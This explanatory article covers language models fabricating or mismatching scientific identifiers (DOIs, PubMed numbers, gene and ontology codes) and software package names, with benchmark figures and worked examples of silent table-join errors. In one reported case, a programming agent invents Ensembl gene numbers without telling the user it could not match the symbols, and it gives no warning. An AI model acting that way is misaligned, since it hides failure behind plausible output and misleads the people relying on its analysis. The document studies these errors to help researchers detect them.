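# Fabricated identifiers and references in scientific databases and research pipelines

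## How scientific records are identified, and how a language model invents an identifier

Scientific databases give each record a unique code, called an identifier, so that people and programs can refer to that record unambiguously. Journal articles, genes, clinical symptoms and deposited datasets all have identifiers. An identifier resolves when looking it up in the issuing database leads to an existing record. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write codes that have the right format but lead to no record or the wrong one. Some of these codes have entered data analyses, curated databases and published papers.

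### The main kinds of identifier

| Identifier | What it names | Example | Issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI | An article, dataset or other document | 10.3389/fdgth.2026.1783907 | Agencies such as Crossref and DataCite, through publishers and repositories |
| PubMed number (PMID) | An entry in the PubMed literature index | 10802651 | US National Library of Medicine |
| Gene symbol | A human gene | TP53 | HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC) |
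| HGNC number | A human gene | HGNC:11998 | HGNC |
| Ensembl number | A gene in the Ensembl genome database | ENSG00000141510 | Ensembl, at the European Bioinformatics Institute |
| Ontology code | A defined concept | HP:0001337 (tremor) | The group that maintains the ontology |
| Dataset accession | A deposited dataset | GSE18105 | The archive that holds the data |

A DOI, or digital object identifier, has two parts. A registration agency assigns the prefix, which begins with 10, to a publisher or repository, and the publisher or repository chooses what follows the slash. PubMed numbers its entries. It used to display two different numbers for the same article, which confused users, and NLM's *Future of the MEDLINE Unique Identifier* (2001) announced that the library would manage its citations by the PubMed number alone.

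Genes have several identifiers. The three gene codes in the table, for example, all refer to tumor protein p53. An ontology is a controlled list of defined concepts, each with a code and an official label. Researchers use the Gene Ontology (GO) to work out which biological processes underlie an experimental result, and clinicians use the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) to record a patient's features and compare diagnoses (Manda, 2025, *Large Language Models in Bio-Ontology Research*). An accession is the identifier that an archive assigns to a deposited dataset, sequence or structure. Papers often describe their data by accession alone. *Genetic underpinnings of type-2 diabetes (T2D) with colorectal cancer (CRC)*, by Ahmmed, Antu and colleagues, lists six accessions from the Gene Expression Omnibus, a US government archive, including GSE18105.

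Software uses these codes as keys for joining records. Suppose one table holds a measurement for each HGNC number, and another lists the diseases linked to each HGNC number. A program merges the rows whose keys are the same string, with no information about which gene the analyst meant. A row whose key has no match usually drops out of the result or gets an empty cell. If the key belongs to a different gene, the row merges normally and the measurement ends up beside the wrong disease. The program may print no message in either case, which makes this a silent error.

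*uCite*, a merger of nine public PubMed citation datasets, documents an error that did not involve a language model. A link tied PubMed number 24747217 to the wrong record in PubMed Central, the library's full-text archive. After the join, the article had 224 cited papers, 110 of them unreliable. In medicine, the codes can inform a diagnosis. In *A Phenotypic Paradigm for Cerebral Palsy Genetics*, Arterbery, Gargano and colleagues (2026) converted the hospital notes of 460 children into HPO codes and passed them to Exomiser. This program ranks a patient's genetic variants partly by how well the coded symptoms fit known diseases, so a wrong code can move the wrong gene up the list.

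### Why a model can write a code with no record behind it

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far and the patterns in its training data, and outputs a likely one. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* attributes invented references to this procedure and gives it as the reason they are unlikely ever to disappear completely.

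When a prompt asks for the HPO code for tremor, a language model assigns a high probability to "HP", a colon and seven digits, because its training text contains many codes in that format. The correct digits, 0001337, become likely only if "tremor" appeared with that code often enough in training for the model to retain the pairing. Otherwise, the probability spreads over many possible digits, and the model still outputs some of them. The model does not check the ontology in either case, and a guessed code looks the same as a recalled one. A model can also decline to answer, or use a search tool and copy the code from the database. Whole references go wrong in the same way. *Comparison of reference management software with new artificial intelligence-based tools* describes fake references that combine plausible journals, years and formatting with fictitious authors and titles.

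A model is more likely to guess some kinds of code than others. TP53 is an abbreviation of its gene's name, so a model that has the name can derive most of the symbol from it. HGNC:11998 has no connection to the wording of the name, so a model has to memorise the whole code. *From memorization to generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) reports how often 600 codes of each type appear in PubMed Central. Gene symbols averaged 9,309 appearances, while HPO codes and HGNC numbers averaged about one. PubMed Central is only a stand-in for what models train on, but the gap is large and is consistent with the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which supplied the right symbol for 98.7% of gene names and the right HGNC number for 8.5%.

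The same researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 600 pairs of each type and tested it on 600 pairs it had not seen. When the model had to name the gene behind an unseen symbol, training corrected 24.7% of its answers and turned 3.7% from right to wrong. When it had to give the code for an unseen HPO term, training corrected 0.2%. Gene symbols follow patterns that a model can learn from examples, but HPO codes do not, so learning the code for tremor does not help a model give the code for ataxia.

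### Four ways an identifier can be wrong

The simplest failure is a fabricated identifier, which a model wrote without looking it up and which does not resolve. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 orthodontic questions to five models that had no search tool. In 69 of the 500 answers, their automatic check could confirm none of the citations, so they separately looked up all 143 DOIs in those answers and found that none were registered. They counted a DOI as absent only when both Crossref and the DOI resolver returned a definite "not found", because a failed connection is not evidence that a DOI is unregistered. The selection favours unregistered DOIs, though, because an answer with an invented DOI that happened to resolve would have counted as having a confirmed citation and been left out of the second check.

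A mismatched identifier resolves, but to something other than what the writer meant. A guide for database curators, AI4Curation's *How to Make Identifiers Hallucination-Resistant*, gives the example of GO:0005515 labelled "DNA binding", when its official label is "protein binding". Comparing the two labels reveals the mistake, but a program that checks only whether the code exists will miss it. Studies do not always separate this error from the previous one. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, report that three of 85 fabricated references carried a correctly resolving identifier, which they call false reassurance. But their raters grouped identifiers that led to the wrong article with dead ones, so the number that resolved may well be higher.

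An invented paper can have a real DOI, because a DOI shows only that somebody registered a document, not that the work is genuine. Zenodo, an open repository that the physics laboratory CERN operates, issues DOIs for files that users upload, and some invented papers with invented authors have acquired real DOIs there. Such a DOI resolves, and the title and authors on the page match the citation because the same person or program supplied both. Comparing the citation with the page therefore does not reveal the fabrication. Someone has to check whether the authors exist and whether anybody did the work.

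Last, an identifier can be real and correct even though the source doesn't support the claim beside it. Citing a source implies that it supports the claim as well as that it exists, a point that Currier (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, quotes from a 2026 audit in *The Lancet*. For example, one earlier study of 1,345 people with cerebral palsy reported a harmful variant of the gene LIPH in a single participant. Variants in this gene cause sparse or woolly hair and, as Arterbery and colleagues point out, no neurological symptoms with a clear connection to cerebral palsy. If a database entry listed LIPH as a cause of cerebral palsy and cited that study, the identifier and title would be correct and the patient would be in the paper, but the claim would still be unsupported. To catch this, a reader has to open the paper and know how little one case can show. The problem is not rare. Of 515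 genes that such studies had named as causes, Arterbery and colleagues found statistical evidence of an association for 89.

### How full a numbering space is

The easiest test of an identifier is an existence check, which looks up the code and passes it if a record comes back. The test's usefulness depends on the share of possible codes in use. If a range contains *N* possible codes and *R* of them belong to records, a code drawn at random from the range passes with probability *R*/*N*.

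About 95% of the PubMed identifiers (PMIDs) up to 42,169,675 lead to a record. The National Library of Medicine assigns the numbers in sequence (University of Zurich, *PMID (PubMed Identifier)*) and never changes or reuses one (California State University, Long Beach, *What is PMID?*). An article in Michigan State University's *Latest Published Research* carries the number 42,169,675, so the sequence had reached at least that point by late May 2026. Macek, Chęciński and colleagues, who searched PubMed that March, put its size at more than 40 million entries (*Standalone Intra-Articular Injections for Temporomandibular Joint Disorders*, 2026).

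The HPO has ten million possible codes, from HP:0000000 to HP:9999999, and uses about one in 500 of them, not counting terms imported from other ontologies. Pericharla and colleagues give approximately 18,800 terms, which is now slightly low, and Arterbery and colleagues count 19,414 in the November 2025 release. OBO Foundry (2026), which monitors biomedical ontologies, lists 22,064 classes for the February 2026 release, but roughly a tenth of the entities in that file are imported, which leaves a little under 20,000. Ontobee's *Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO)* lists 32,772 for the September 2026 release, a figure that also includes imported terms.

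The table adds two more ranges, with the record counts that Pericharla and colleagues give for genes and for GO.

| Range | Possible codes | Records | Share in use | Random codes per 1,000 that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed numbers up to May 2026 | 42.2 million | over 40 million | about 95% | about 950 |
| HGNC numbers of up to five digits | 99,999 | about 44,400 | 44% | about 440 |
| GO codes | 10 million | 43,303 | 0.43% | about 4 |
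| HPO codes | 10 million | 19,414 | 0.19% | about 2 |

An existence check catches about one in twenty invented PubMed numbers, such as 99999999, which is far above the current maximum. The rest lead to real articles on unrelated subjects, since a random number has around a one in 40 million chance of matching the intended article. Even a model that picked eight-digit numbers uniformly at random would land on a record about a third of the time, and a model that imitates the numbers in its training data will mostly stay within the range in use. This weakens any study that treats a retrieved record as confirmation. For example, Allaf and Ozcan's automatic check passed any PubMed number that returned a record, so it would have missed nearly all invented ones. Catching them requires comparing the retrieved title with the cited title.

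The same check rejects 998 of every 1,000 randomly invented HPO codes, which makes it a useful first filter. But a model's errors are not random, and related concepts often have neighbouring codes. Seizure is HP:0001250, ataxia HP:0001251 and spasticity HP:0001257, while dystonia is HP:0001332 and tremor HP:0001337. A model that gets only the last digit of the seizure code wrong can produce the code for ataxia, which passes the check because it exists. The check therefore probably misses more than two in 1,000 wrong codes when a model has partly learned the right one, so the label needs checking here too.

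The chance that an invented DOI matches a real one depends on the publisher, because each publisher designs its own suffixes. The DOI of the article by Macek and colleagues ends in jcm15135208, which is the journal's abbreviation followed by volume 15, issue 13 and article 5208. Changing the last digit would probably produce the DOI of another article in the same journal. If a publisher uses long arbitrary strings, an invented suffix will almost never match a real DOI.

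### Errors from before language models

Wrong identifiers were entering the literature long before chatbots, and the most familiar cause is the spreadsheet. Microsoft Excel reads some gene symbols as dates, so that SEPT2 becomes 2-Sep and MARCH1 becomes 1-Mar. Mark Ziemann and colleagues reported in 2016 that about a fifth of genomics papers with gene lists in supplementary Excel files contained such conversions. HGNC eventually renamed the affected genes to prevent this, with SEPT2 becoming SEPTIN2 and MARCH1 becoming MARCHF1, among others. The problem came from using meaningful symbols as identifiers. Excel would have left an entry such as HGNC:11998 unchanged.

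Nucleotide sequences, the strings of letters that specify a piece of DNA or RNA, can be mismatched just as identifiers can. A paper may state that a short sequence targets one gene when it matches another gene or none. Jennifer Byrne, Cyril Labbé and colleagues built Seek & Blastn, a program that compares stated targets with sequence databases. Their group used it to screen more than 11,700 papers, checked the results by hand, and reported in 2022 that 712 of the papers contained at least one wrongly identified sequence.

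Byrne's group later found human cell line names that match no indexed line. Seven of these names, including BGC-803 and HGC-7901, appeared in 235 papers as if they were independent cell lines, but the researchers found no publication describing how these lines were established. Some papers named a repository as the supplier, but the repositories' online catalogues did not list the lines.

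## Invented gene and ontology identifiers in data analysis

In *Claude invented my gene IDs*, Tommy Tang describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to highlight some genes on a volcano plot. Each point on the plot is a gene, placed by how much its activity differs between two groups of samples and how strong the statistical evidence for the difference is. Tang's data listed genes by Ensembl number, but he gave the agent gene symbols. The agent made up numbers in the right format, ENSG followed by 11 digits, instead of reporting that it could not match the symbols to the data. Tang got no error message or warning.

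Tang, a director of bioinformatics, caught the mistake by checking the table that pairs symbols with Ensembl numbers and by noticing that his positive control, a gene whose behaviour he already knew, was in the wrong place on the plot. The gene should have been more active.

The number used for the misplaced control probably belonged to another gene, which would make it a mismatched identifier rather than a fabricated one. Every point on the plot comes from a row of data, so a number that belonged to no gene would have highlighted nothing. Human genes occupy only the low end of Ensembl's 11-digit range (TP53 is number 141,510), so a model that reproduces the leading zeros can easily generate a real gene's number.

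This is one practitioner's report. Tang does not list the invented numbers or name the model version, and nothing in his account suggests that the faulty plot reached anyone else. He was lucky that the error affected a gene he knew about. Checking a control gene reveals little about the other genes on a plot, which are usually there because nobody knows yet how they behave, but the mapping table covers all of them.

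### What a wrong code does to a table

Suppose a model gives an analyst the Ensembl IDs for three genes. The ID for TP53 is correct, the one for BRCA1 does not exist, and the one for EGFR belongs to KRAS. The analyst joins this list to a table of measurements. The measurements below are made up.

| Gene wanted | Number supplied | Correct value | Join that keeps only matches | Join that keeps the whole list |
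|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 | ENSG00000141510 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| BRCA1 | ENSG00000999048 (no such gene) | 0.8 | row dropped | missing value |
| EGFR | ENSG00000133703 (KRAS) | 2.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The merge functions in R and in the Python library pandas, two of the most common tools for this work, keep only matching rows by default. Neither prints a message when the BRCA1 row is dropped. An analyst would notice one missing row out of three, but probably not one out of 3,000.

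If the join keeps the whole list, BRCA1 stays in the table with a missing value. The join gives no warning, so whether anybody notices depends on the next step. R's `mean()` returns a missing value if any input is missing, which alerts the analyst. pandas' `mean()` ignores missing values and averages the rest. In this example, it returns 0.45 instead of the true average of 1.63.

In both versions, the EGFR row causes no later step to fail, because its value is a real measurement of a real gene. The row looks like the correct one above it, so people will notice the error only if they compare the identifier with the gene's official symbol or know enough biology to find the value odd.

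A script that looks up a pandas row by name halts with an error if the name is absent. But scripts that highlight genes on a plot often check whether each gene in the data is on a list. An invented identifier on that list matches nothing, so the plot has one fewer highlighted point and the script raises no error.

Rows also go missing for innocent reasons, which makes analysts less likely to investigate. *Biomedical Knowledge Composition* (2026) points out that Ensembl retires gene identifiers when it revises its annotation. Identifiers from different databases can also refer to different things. For p53, HGNC:11998 identifies the gene, P04637 the protein and NM_000546 one of the transcripts, the RNA copies of the gene. Even a real lookup by symbol can fail. According to *Protein-coding genes in humans and model mammals (mouse, rat and pig)*, some symbols return a result from Ensembl's search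 tool only when entered as official symbols, some only when entered as synonyms, and others return different results depending on which option the user picks. An agent's failure to match a symbol is therefore an ordinary problem that an analyst could deal with if the agent reported it.

### What models recall without a database

Pericharla and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, all without search tools. For each terminology, they ranked the codes by how often each appears in PubMed Central, split the ranking into 20 equal groups and drew 30 codes from each, which gave 600 pairs of a name and a code. They left out codes with no recorded use and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly.

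They then fine-tuned the smallest model (trained it further) on these pairs and tested it on both these and 600 withheld pairs. The model saw each training pair up to 100 times, in five wordings over up to 20 passes. The last two columns of the table give the share of answers that changed from wrong to right.

| Task | Llama 8B (%) | Llama 70B (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Trained pairs corrected (%) | Withheld pairs corrected (%) |
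|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene name to symbol | 79.5 | 95.0 | 98.7 | 19.5 | 8.2 |
| Symbol to gene name | 45.8 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 50.5 | 24.7 |
| GO term to code | 1.0 | 13.5 | 33.3 | 42.8 | 1.2 |
| GO code to term | 0.2 | 3.8 | 17.0 | 5.7 | 0.2 |
| HPO term to code | 0.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 20.7 | 0.2 |
| HPO code to term | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gene name to HGNC number | 0.0 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
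| HGNC number to gene name | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

After training, the small model scored 43.7% on Gene Ontology (GO) codes, against 33.3% for GPT-4o, but it had only memorised the codes it was trained on. On withheld GO terms, training corrected 1.2% of answers and introduced errors in 1.3%, so the model was no better than before. Testing it only on the training codes would wrongly suggest that it had learned the ontology.

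Even when the task was only to memorise pairs, training corrected just seven of 600 HGNC numbers. The researchers used one training method with one group of settings. A more aggressive setup might have corrected many more of the trained pairs, but would probably have corrected few of the withheld ones.

GPT-4o gave the right code for 8.8% of HPO terms, but it could not name any term from its code. Asking the model what a code stands for, without access to the ontology, is therefore not a useful way to check whether the code is right.

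Pericharla and colleagues explain the pattern by two properties of a code. One is popularity, or how often the code appears in text that a model may have trained on. Among the HPO pairs in the training list, the codes that the small model learned had appeared in an average of 2.5 PubMed Central articles, and the ones it still got wrong in 0.6. For GO codes, the averages were 15.0 and 3.1. The frequency of the code matters rather than that of the concept. The names of the sampled HPO terms appeared about 28,000 times on average and their codes about once, so a model's training text can include a great deal about tremor but hardly ever its code.

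The other property is whether the code means anything. To measure this, the researchers checked whether Llama's embedding of each name (the string of numbers that represents it internally) was closer to the embedding of its own code than to those of other codes. Gene names were closer to their own symbols, but GO, HPO and HGNC numbers showed no comparable pattern. This would explain why practice with some gene symbols helped with others.

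The two explanations are hard to separate. Gene symbols are meaningful, but they are also thousands of times more common than HGNC numbers, so fine-tuning may have worked partly by helping the model use pairs it had already seen. The researchers also acknowledge that the differences in the embeddings were modest. A test with rare but meaningful symbols would be more decisive. Under either explanation, analysts can expect a model's gene symbols to be usually right and its HGNC numbers to be usually wrong.

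### Rare terms and whole ontologies

Testing models on a sample of codes in use overstates their accuracy across all codes if many codes are rarely used. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on all 18,988 terms in one HPO release. GPT-4o gave the right code for 8.8% of the terms and Llama for 9.3%. On the 4,023 GO terms for parts of the cell, GPT-4o scored 17.8% and Llama 16.7%.

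Curators had never used 40.4% of the HPO terms to describe a disease, and GPT-4o answered correctly for only 0.3% of these. This implies that it was right for roughly 15% of the terms that curators had used at least once. Its failures are therefore fairly predictable. A statistical model that used only features such as a term's length, its place in the ontology and how often its code appears could predict whether GPT-4o's answer was right with 95% accuracy, although always guessing "wrong" would have scored about 91%.

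Models were more likely to get an HPO code right if it began with three zeros, even after Hier and colleagues controlled for how often curators used the term. They attribute this to the way models split numbers into tokens. Another possible explanation is that low numbers tend to belong to the ontology's oldest terms, which have had more time to appear in the literature.

Rewording the request does little to improve accuracy. *Reframing ontology fact acquisition during large language model fine-tuning* tested four wordings of a request for HPO codes on 100 terms each, and accuracy ranged from 6% to 10%.

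*MSeqDR PMD-VR* (Shen, Lott and colleagues, 2026) describes precautions against fabrication in a registry of about 11,000 published cases of mitochondrial disease, a group of rare inherited disorders. Conventional software did most of the data conversion until early 2025, but the team has begun to use models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to turn case descriptions into standard terms. The models can look up codes in a local database that contains the HPO instead of relying on memory, and people check the output.

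### Most wrong codes belong to something else

A model's wrong codes are far from random. If they were random, checking whether each one exists would catch nearly all of them in GO, where only about four codes in 1,000 are in use. In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) asked four models for the code of every term in GO and in Uberon, an ontology of anatomy. They also tested 11,494 codes from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and 30,000 entries from Wikidata, a general knowledge base. GPT-4 did best on all four datasets.

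| Resource | GPT-4's correct codes (%) | Share of its wrong answers that were non-existent codes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | 37.5 | 30.2 |
| Gene Ontology | 12.7 | 7.6 |
| Uberon | 1.3 | 15.9 |
| Wikidata | 0.7 | 15.1 |

An existence check would therefore have rejected fewer than one in twelve of GPT-4's wrong GO answers. Most of the others were real codes for other terms. *Multiple Confabulations Found in Bioinformatics Tasks* reports a similar pattern when free chatbots convert gene identifiers. Most wrong answers were the identifiers of other genes, and only some did not exist. In a table join, silent errors like the EGFR one are therefore more typical than missing rows like the one for BRCA1.

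The wrong terms also often resemble the right ones. Bombieri and colleagues measured the overlap between the label they had asked about and the label of the returned code, dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both labels. "Heart valve morphogenesis" and "heart trabecula morphogenesis" share two of four words and score 0.5. GPT-4's wrong GO answers averaged 0.34. Someone who skims the official labels may well miss such an error, so a check has to require an exact match between the requested label and the official one.

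Other mistakes are easy to spot when the code is checked against its official label. Caufield (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Reality for Biomedical Information Extraction*, estimates that when a user gives GPT-4o a list of Gene Ontology (GO) terms and asks for their codes, over 90% of its answers are likely to be wrong in some way. Caufield's sample output pairs GO:0090729 with "ectopic germ cell programmed cell death", but the code's official label is "toxin activity".

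Repetition is another warning sign. GPT-4 used 12,308 different codes to answer questions about 42,854 GO terms, or one code for every three or four terms. Every GO term has its own code, so when two terms in a table share one, at least one term has the wrong code. A program can check for shared codes without consulting the ontology. The check is less likely to catch errors in a short list, because a model has fewer chances to repeat a code.

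Bombieri and colleagues also tried asking the same question several times. They scored the consistency of the answers as 1 − (*U* − 1)/(*M* − 1), where *M* is the number of times they asked and *U* is the number of different answers. With eleven answers, the score is 1 if all are identical and 0 if all are different. Repeating a question with the model's randomness set to zero did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, since the model tended to give the same answer either way. Varying the randomness or asking in five languages was more informative. When they grouped GO terms by how often the term and its code appear together on the web, GPT-3.5 was most accurate in the groups where it answered most consistently, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.85.

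These correlations describe groups of 20 terms, so they don't show that a consistent answer about any one term is correct. Inconsistency is a more useful signal because if a model gives three different codes for the same term, at least two must be wrong. Looking the term up takes less time than asking again.

In *Gene Set Summarization Using Large Language Models*, Joachimiak, Caufield and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to name the GO terms that a group of genes has in common. They left the codes for those terms to a separate program because they had seen the models invent plausible ones.

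### Ensembl numbers in the GeneTuring benchmark

In *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested ten model setups on 1,600 questions across 16 genomics tasks and graded 48,000 answers by hand. In one task, the models had to convert 100 Ensembl numbers, the type of code that went wrong in Tang's plot, into gene symbols. GPT-4o got 99% wrong without web access and 99% right with it.

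The previous generation of models had made almost no progress on this task. *GeneGPT* (2023) reports that ChatGPT scored zero on GeneTuring's gene name conversion. Tang needed the opposite conversion, from symbol to number, which may be somewhat easier, since GPT-4o did better in that direction with GO codes. Even so, an agent that writes Ensembl numbers from memory will probably get most of them wrong.

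In the benchmark, models often admitted that they could not answer when asked to match a DNA sequence to a genome. Gemini Advanced, for example, replied that it could not determine the organism from such a short sequence. But models rarely declined to convert Ensembl numbers to gene symbols, and most gave a wrong symbol, which fits Tang's experience. Shang and colleagues argue that admitting ignorance is important because it sends the user to another source, whereas a confident wrong answer can lead to laboratory work on the wrong gene.

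### Newer models

Most of these figures come from models released in 2023 and 2024, so they do not measure the error rates of late-2026 models. Larger models recalled more codes in every comparison by Pericharla and colleagues where any model scored above 1%, so recall has probably improved since. Many current models can also look codes up, but Tang's case shows that a programming agent can run a lookup and still write a number from memory.

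The 2026 evidence on models without tools is less direct. *MetaHarmonizer* (Li, Dhal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could match descriptions of health conditions to terms in the Experimental Factor Ontology, which researchers use to annotate experiments. The model chose the right term 54.9% of the time and hallucinated 34.5% of its answers. With the full list of 17,638 labels in the prompt, accuracy rose to 63.7% and hallucinations fell to 6.0%. The test appears to have scored labels rather than numeric codes, which would be harder for a model to recall.

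Another experiment by Li and colleagues supports the idea that models remember readable names well. They tested five Claude and Gemini models on 736 column names from the Genomic Data Commons, a US cancer data archive. These names are descriptive words, and the archive's documentation is public. Without seeing the list, three of the models reproduced 80% to 100% of the names the researchers probed for. When the researchers replaced all 736 names with new ones of the same meaning, the models' accuracy at matching columns fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, which shows that part of their earlier accuracy came from memory.

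The most recent test, *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* (2026), compares how well models identify a human protein from its name, gene symbol and accession in UniProt, the main protein database. It finds that what a model can retrieve about a protein depends on which of these the question contains. Some questions pair the accession with the correct gene symbol, to measure how much of the gap in performance the symbol closes, while others pair it with a different gene's symbol, to test whether the model follows the wrong symbol. The mismatched pairs resemble a mislabelled row in a table, where a model has to notice that the code and name disagree.

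There is little reason to rely on a model's memory when the correct codes are in public databases, even though larger models may keep improving and a developer could train one on the ontology files.

### Accessions, variant numbers and trial numbers

There is less evidence about other identifiers that analysts use every day than about gene and ontology codes. GeneTuring covers one type, the numbers that identify single-letter differences in DNA between people. GPT-4o was wrong about the chromosome for almost every one of these variants, and web access made little difference, probably because many rare variants hardly appear on ordinary web pages. A version of GPT-4o connected to the US government's genetic databases answered all of these questions correctly.

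These were test questions that gave a number and asked what it refers to, rather than asking for the number. None of the studies above measures how often invented dataset accessions, protein structure codes, variant numbers or clinical trial numbers enter real analyses, so any estimate would be a guess.

Invented identifiers are harder to catch in a database that has assigned a larger share of its possible codes. The Protein Data Bank, which archives protein structures, has traditionally used codes made of a digit from 1 to 9 followed by three letters or digits. That format allows about 420,000 codes, and the archive holds roughly 250,000 structures, so more than half of randomly invented codes would match a real structure. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, has more than half a million studies spread over about seven million numbers, so checking whether a number exists would catch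 most random inventions.

A wrong dataset accession may be easier to notice than a wrong gene number. Anyone who downloads the wrong dataset from the Gene Expression Omnibus will usually see unfamiliar samples, or the wrong tissue or species, as soon as they open the file. The error is more likely to go unnoticed when the accession appears only in a paper's methods section or a table of sources, because the analysis can run correctly on other data without anyone opening the record.

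## Software packages and functions that do not exist

Research code relies heavily on software that other people wrote. A package is a bundle of code that users install by name, and a registry is a public database of packages in which every name is unique. Python programmers mostly install packages from the PyPI registry, and JavaScript programmers from npm. R users get general packages from CRAN and biological ones from Bioconductor. The packages that a script needs are its dependencies. Most packages have dependencies of their own, which the installer fetches automatically.

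A package name is an identifier, and a language model can invent one just as it can invent an Ensembl gene number. Installing a package puts somebody's code on the computer and may run it, whereas looking up a gene number only returns a record. Models also invent parts of real packages, such as functions (named operations) and arguments (the settings a user passes to a function).

| What the model invents | Usual result | Exception |
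|---|---|---|
| A function | The program stops with an error | The name belongs to a different, real function |
| An argument | The program stops with an error | The function accepts extra arguments and ignores this one |
| A package | The installation fails | Somebody has registered the name, so the installer downloads their code |

### Functions

If a model writes code that calls a function the pandas library does not have, Python stops at that line with an `AttributeError`. R stops at a missing function with the message "could not find function". Both languages look up the name only when they reach the line, so a mistake near the end of a script may not appear until hours into an analysis. It is still easy to find, because both error messages include the function's name.

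*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on three sets of Python problems that require libraries. Between 8.1% and 40% of the answers used library features that do not exist, depending on the model and the problem set. The models were mostly old or small, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, so current models probably do better.

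Programmers can look for these mistakes without running the code by using tools such as Mypy and Pyright, which compare each call with a description of the library. The tools that Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested caught between 14% and 85% of the invented features, and a manual review showed that no tool of this kind can catch some of the errors.

Checking code with another language model is less reliable than checking it against the documentation. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a program that looks up function names in a library's documentation. The program raised no false alarms, but it missed some invented calls that shared a name with a real function. A language model given the same job raised 8 false alarms on code from Qwen2.5 and 10 on code from Codestral, and it missed 8 invented calls in each set.

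### Arguments that R ignores

An invented argument usually stops the program too. But many R functions have a parameter, written `...`, that accepts any number of extra arguments to pass on to other functions. If none of those functions uses an extra argument, R discards it without a message.

Suppose three hospitals report average recovery times of 4, 10 and 10 days, based on 800, 100 and 100 patients. The average across all patients is (4 × 800 + 10 × 100 + 10 × 100) / 1,000 = 5.2 days. R's `weighted.mean()` calculates this if the user passes the patient numbers as the argument `w`. A model could easily write `weights` instead, which is the correct name in `lm()`, R's linear regression function.

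```r
weighted.mean(c(4, 10, 10), w = c(800, 100, 100))
# 5.2

weighted.mean(c(4, 10, 10), weights = c(800, 100, 100))
# 8
```

If the argument has the wrong name, R puts the patient numbers in `...`, ignores them and calculates the ordinary average, (4 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 8, without an error message. Like a gene identifier that belongs to another gene, the mistake is easy to miss, because the word "weights" appears next to the right numbers in the code and eight days is a believable recovery time.

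The example is adapted from tidyverse's *Inspect the dots*, a guide for R developers, in which the misspelling `wt` changes a weighted mean from 1 to 0. In a simpler example from r-lib, a group that maintains tools for R developers, `mean(1, 2, 3, 4)` returns 1 because `mean()` averages only its first argument.

Developers can prevent the problem with `check_dots_used()`, a function in the rlang package that raises an error if an extra argument goes unused. Analysts can write a small wrapper that applies this check to someone else's function. According to the tidyverse guide, however, the check does not work with functions that capture their arguments as code instead of evaluating them.

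Python functions can also collect extra arguments, through a parameter usually written `**kwargs`, and may ignore them. Nobody knows how often models make this mistake in either language. Miranda-Pena and colleagues, for example, counted invented features by the errors they caused, so their figures leave out arguments that Python accepted and ignored.

### How often models invent packages

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, reports the first large test for invented package names. Sixteen models from 2023 and 2024 generated 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples in response to programming questions. Some questions came from the forum Stack Overflow, and Llama 2 wrote the others from the descriptions of popular packages.

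It is hard to tell from code alone which packages it needs, because a Python `import` line names a module, whose name can differ from its package's. For example, `import sklearn` loads a module from the package scikit-learn. Spracklen and colleagues therefore collected the install commands in the answers and also asked each model which packages it would need. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from a January 2024 list of all PyPI or npm packages.

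Of 2.23 million package names, 440,445 (19.7%) were invented, including 205,474 distinct names. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

The researchers then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. A name that recurs is more dangerous because many users may receive it. However, 81% of the invented names each came from only one of the 16 models.

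Few of the invented names were simple misspellings. Only 13.4% of the Python ones were within two characters of a real package name. Some errors came from confusion between languages, since 8.7% of the invented Python names were real JavaScript packages and 293 names were real R packages on CRAN.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five newer models the same questions in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries that November. The first three numeric columns give the share of package mentions that were invented.

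| Model | Python (%) | JavaScript (%) | Both (%) | Answers with an invented package (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 3.63 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 4.09 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64 | 2.74 | 4.77 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 4.80 | 2.66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95 | 2.67 | 5.02 | 2.15 |

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the test, did about as well as the commercial ones. But no model beat GPT-4 Turbo's rate from two years earlier. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of answers with an invented package, partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

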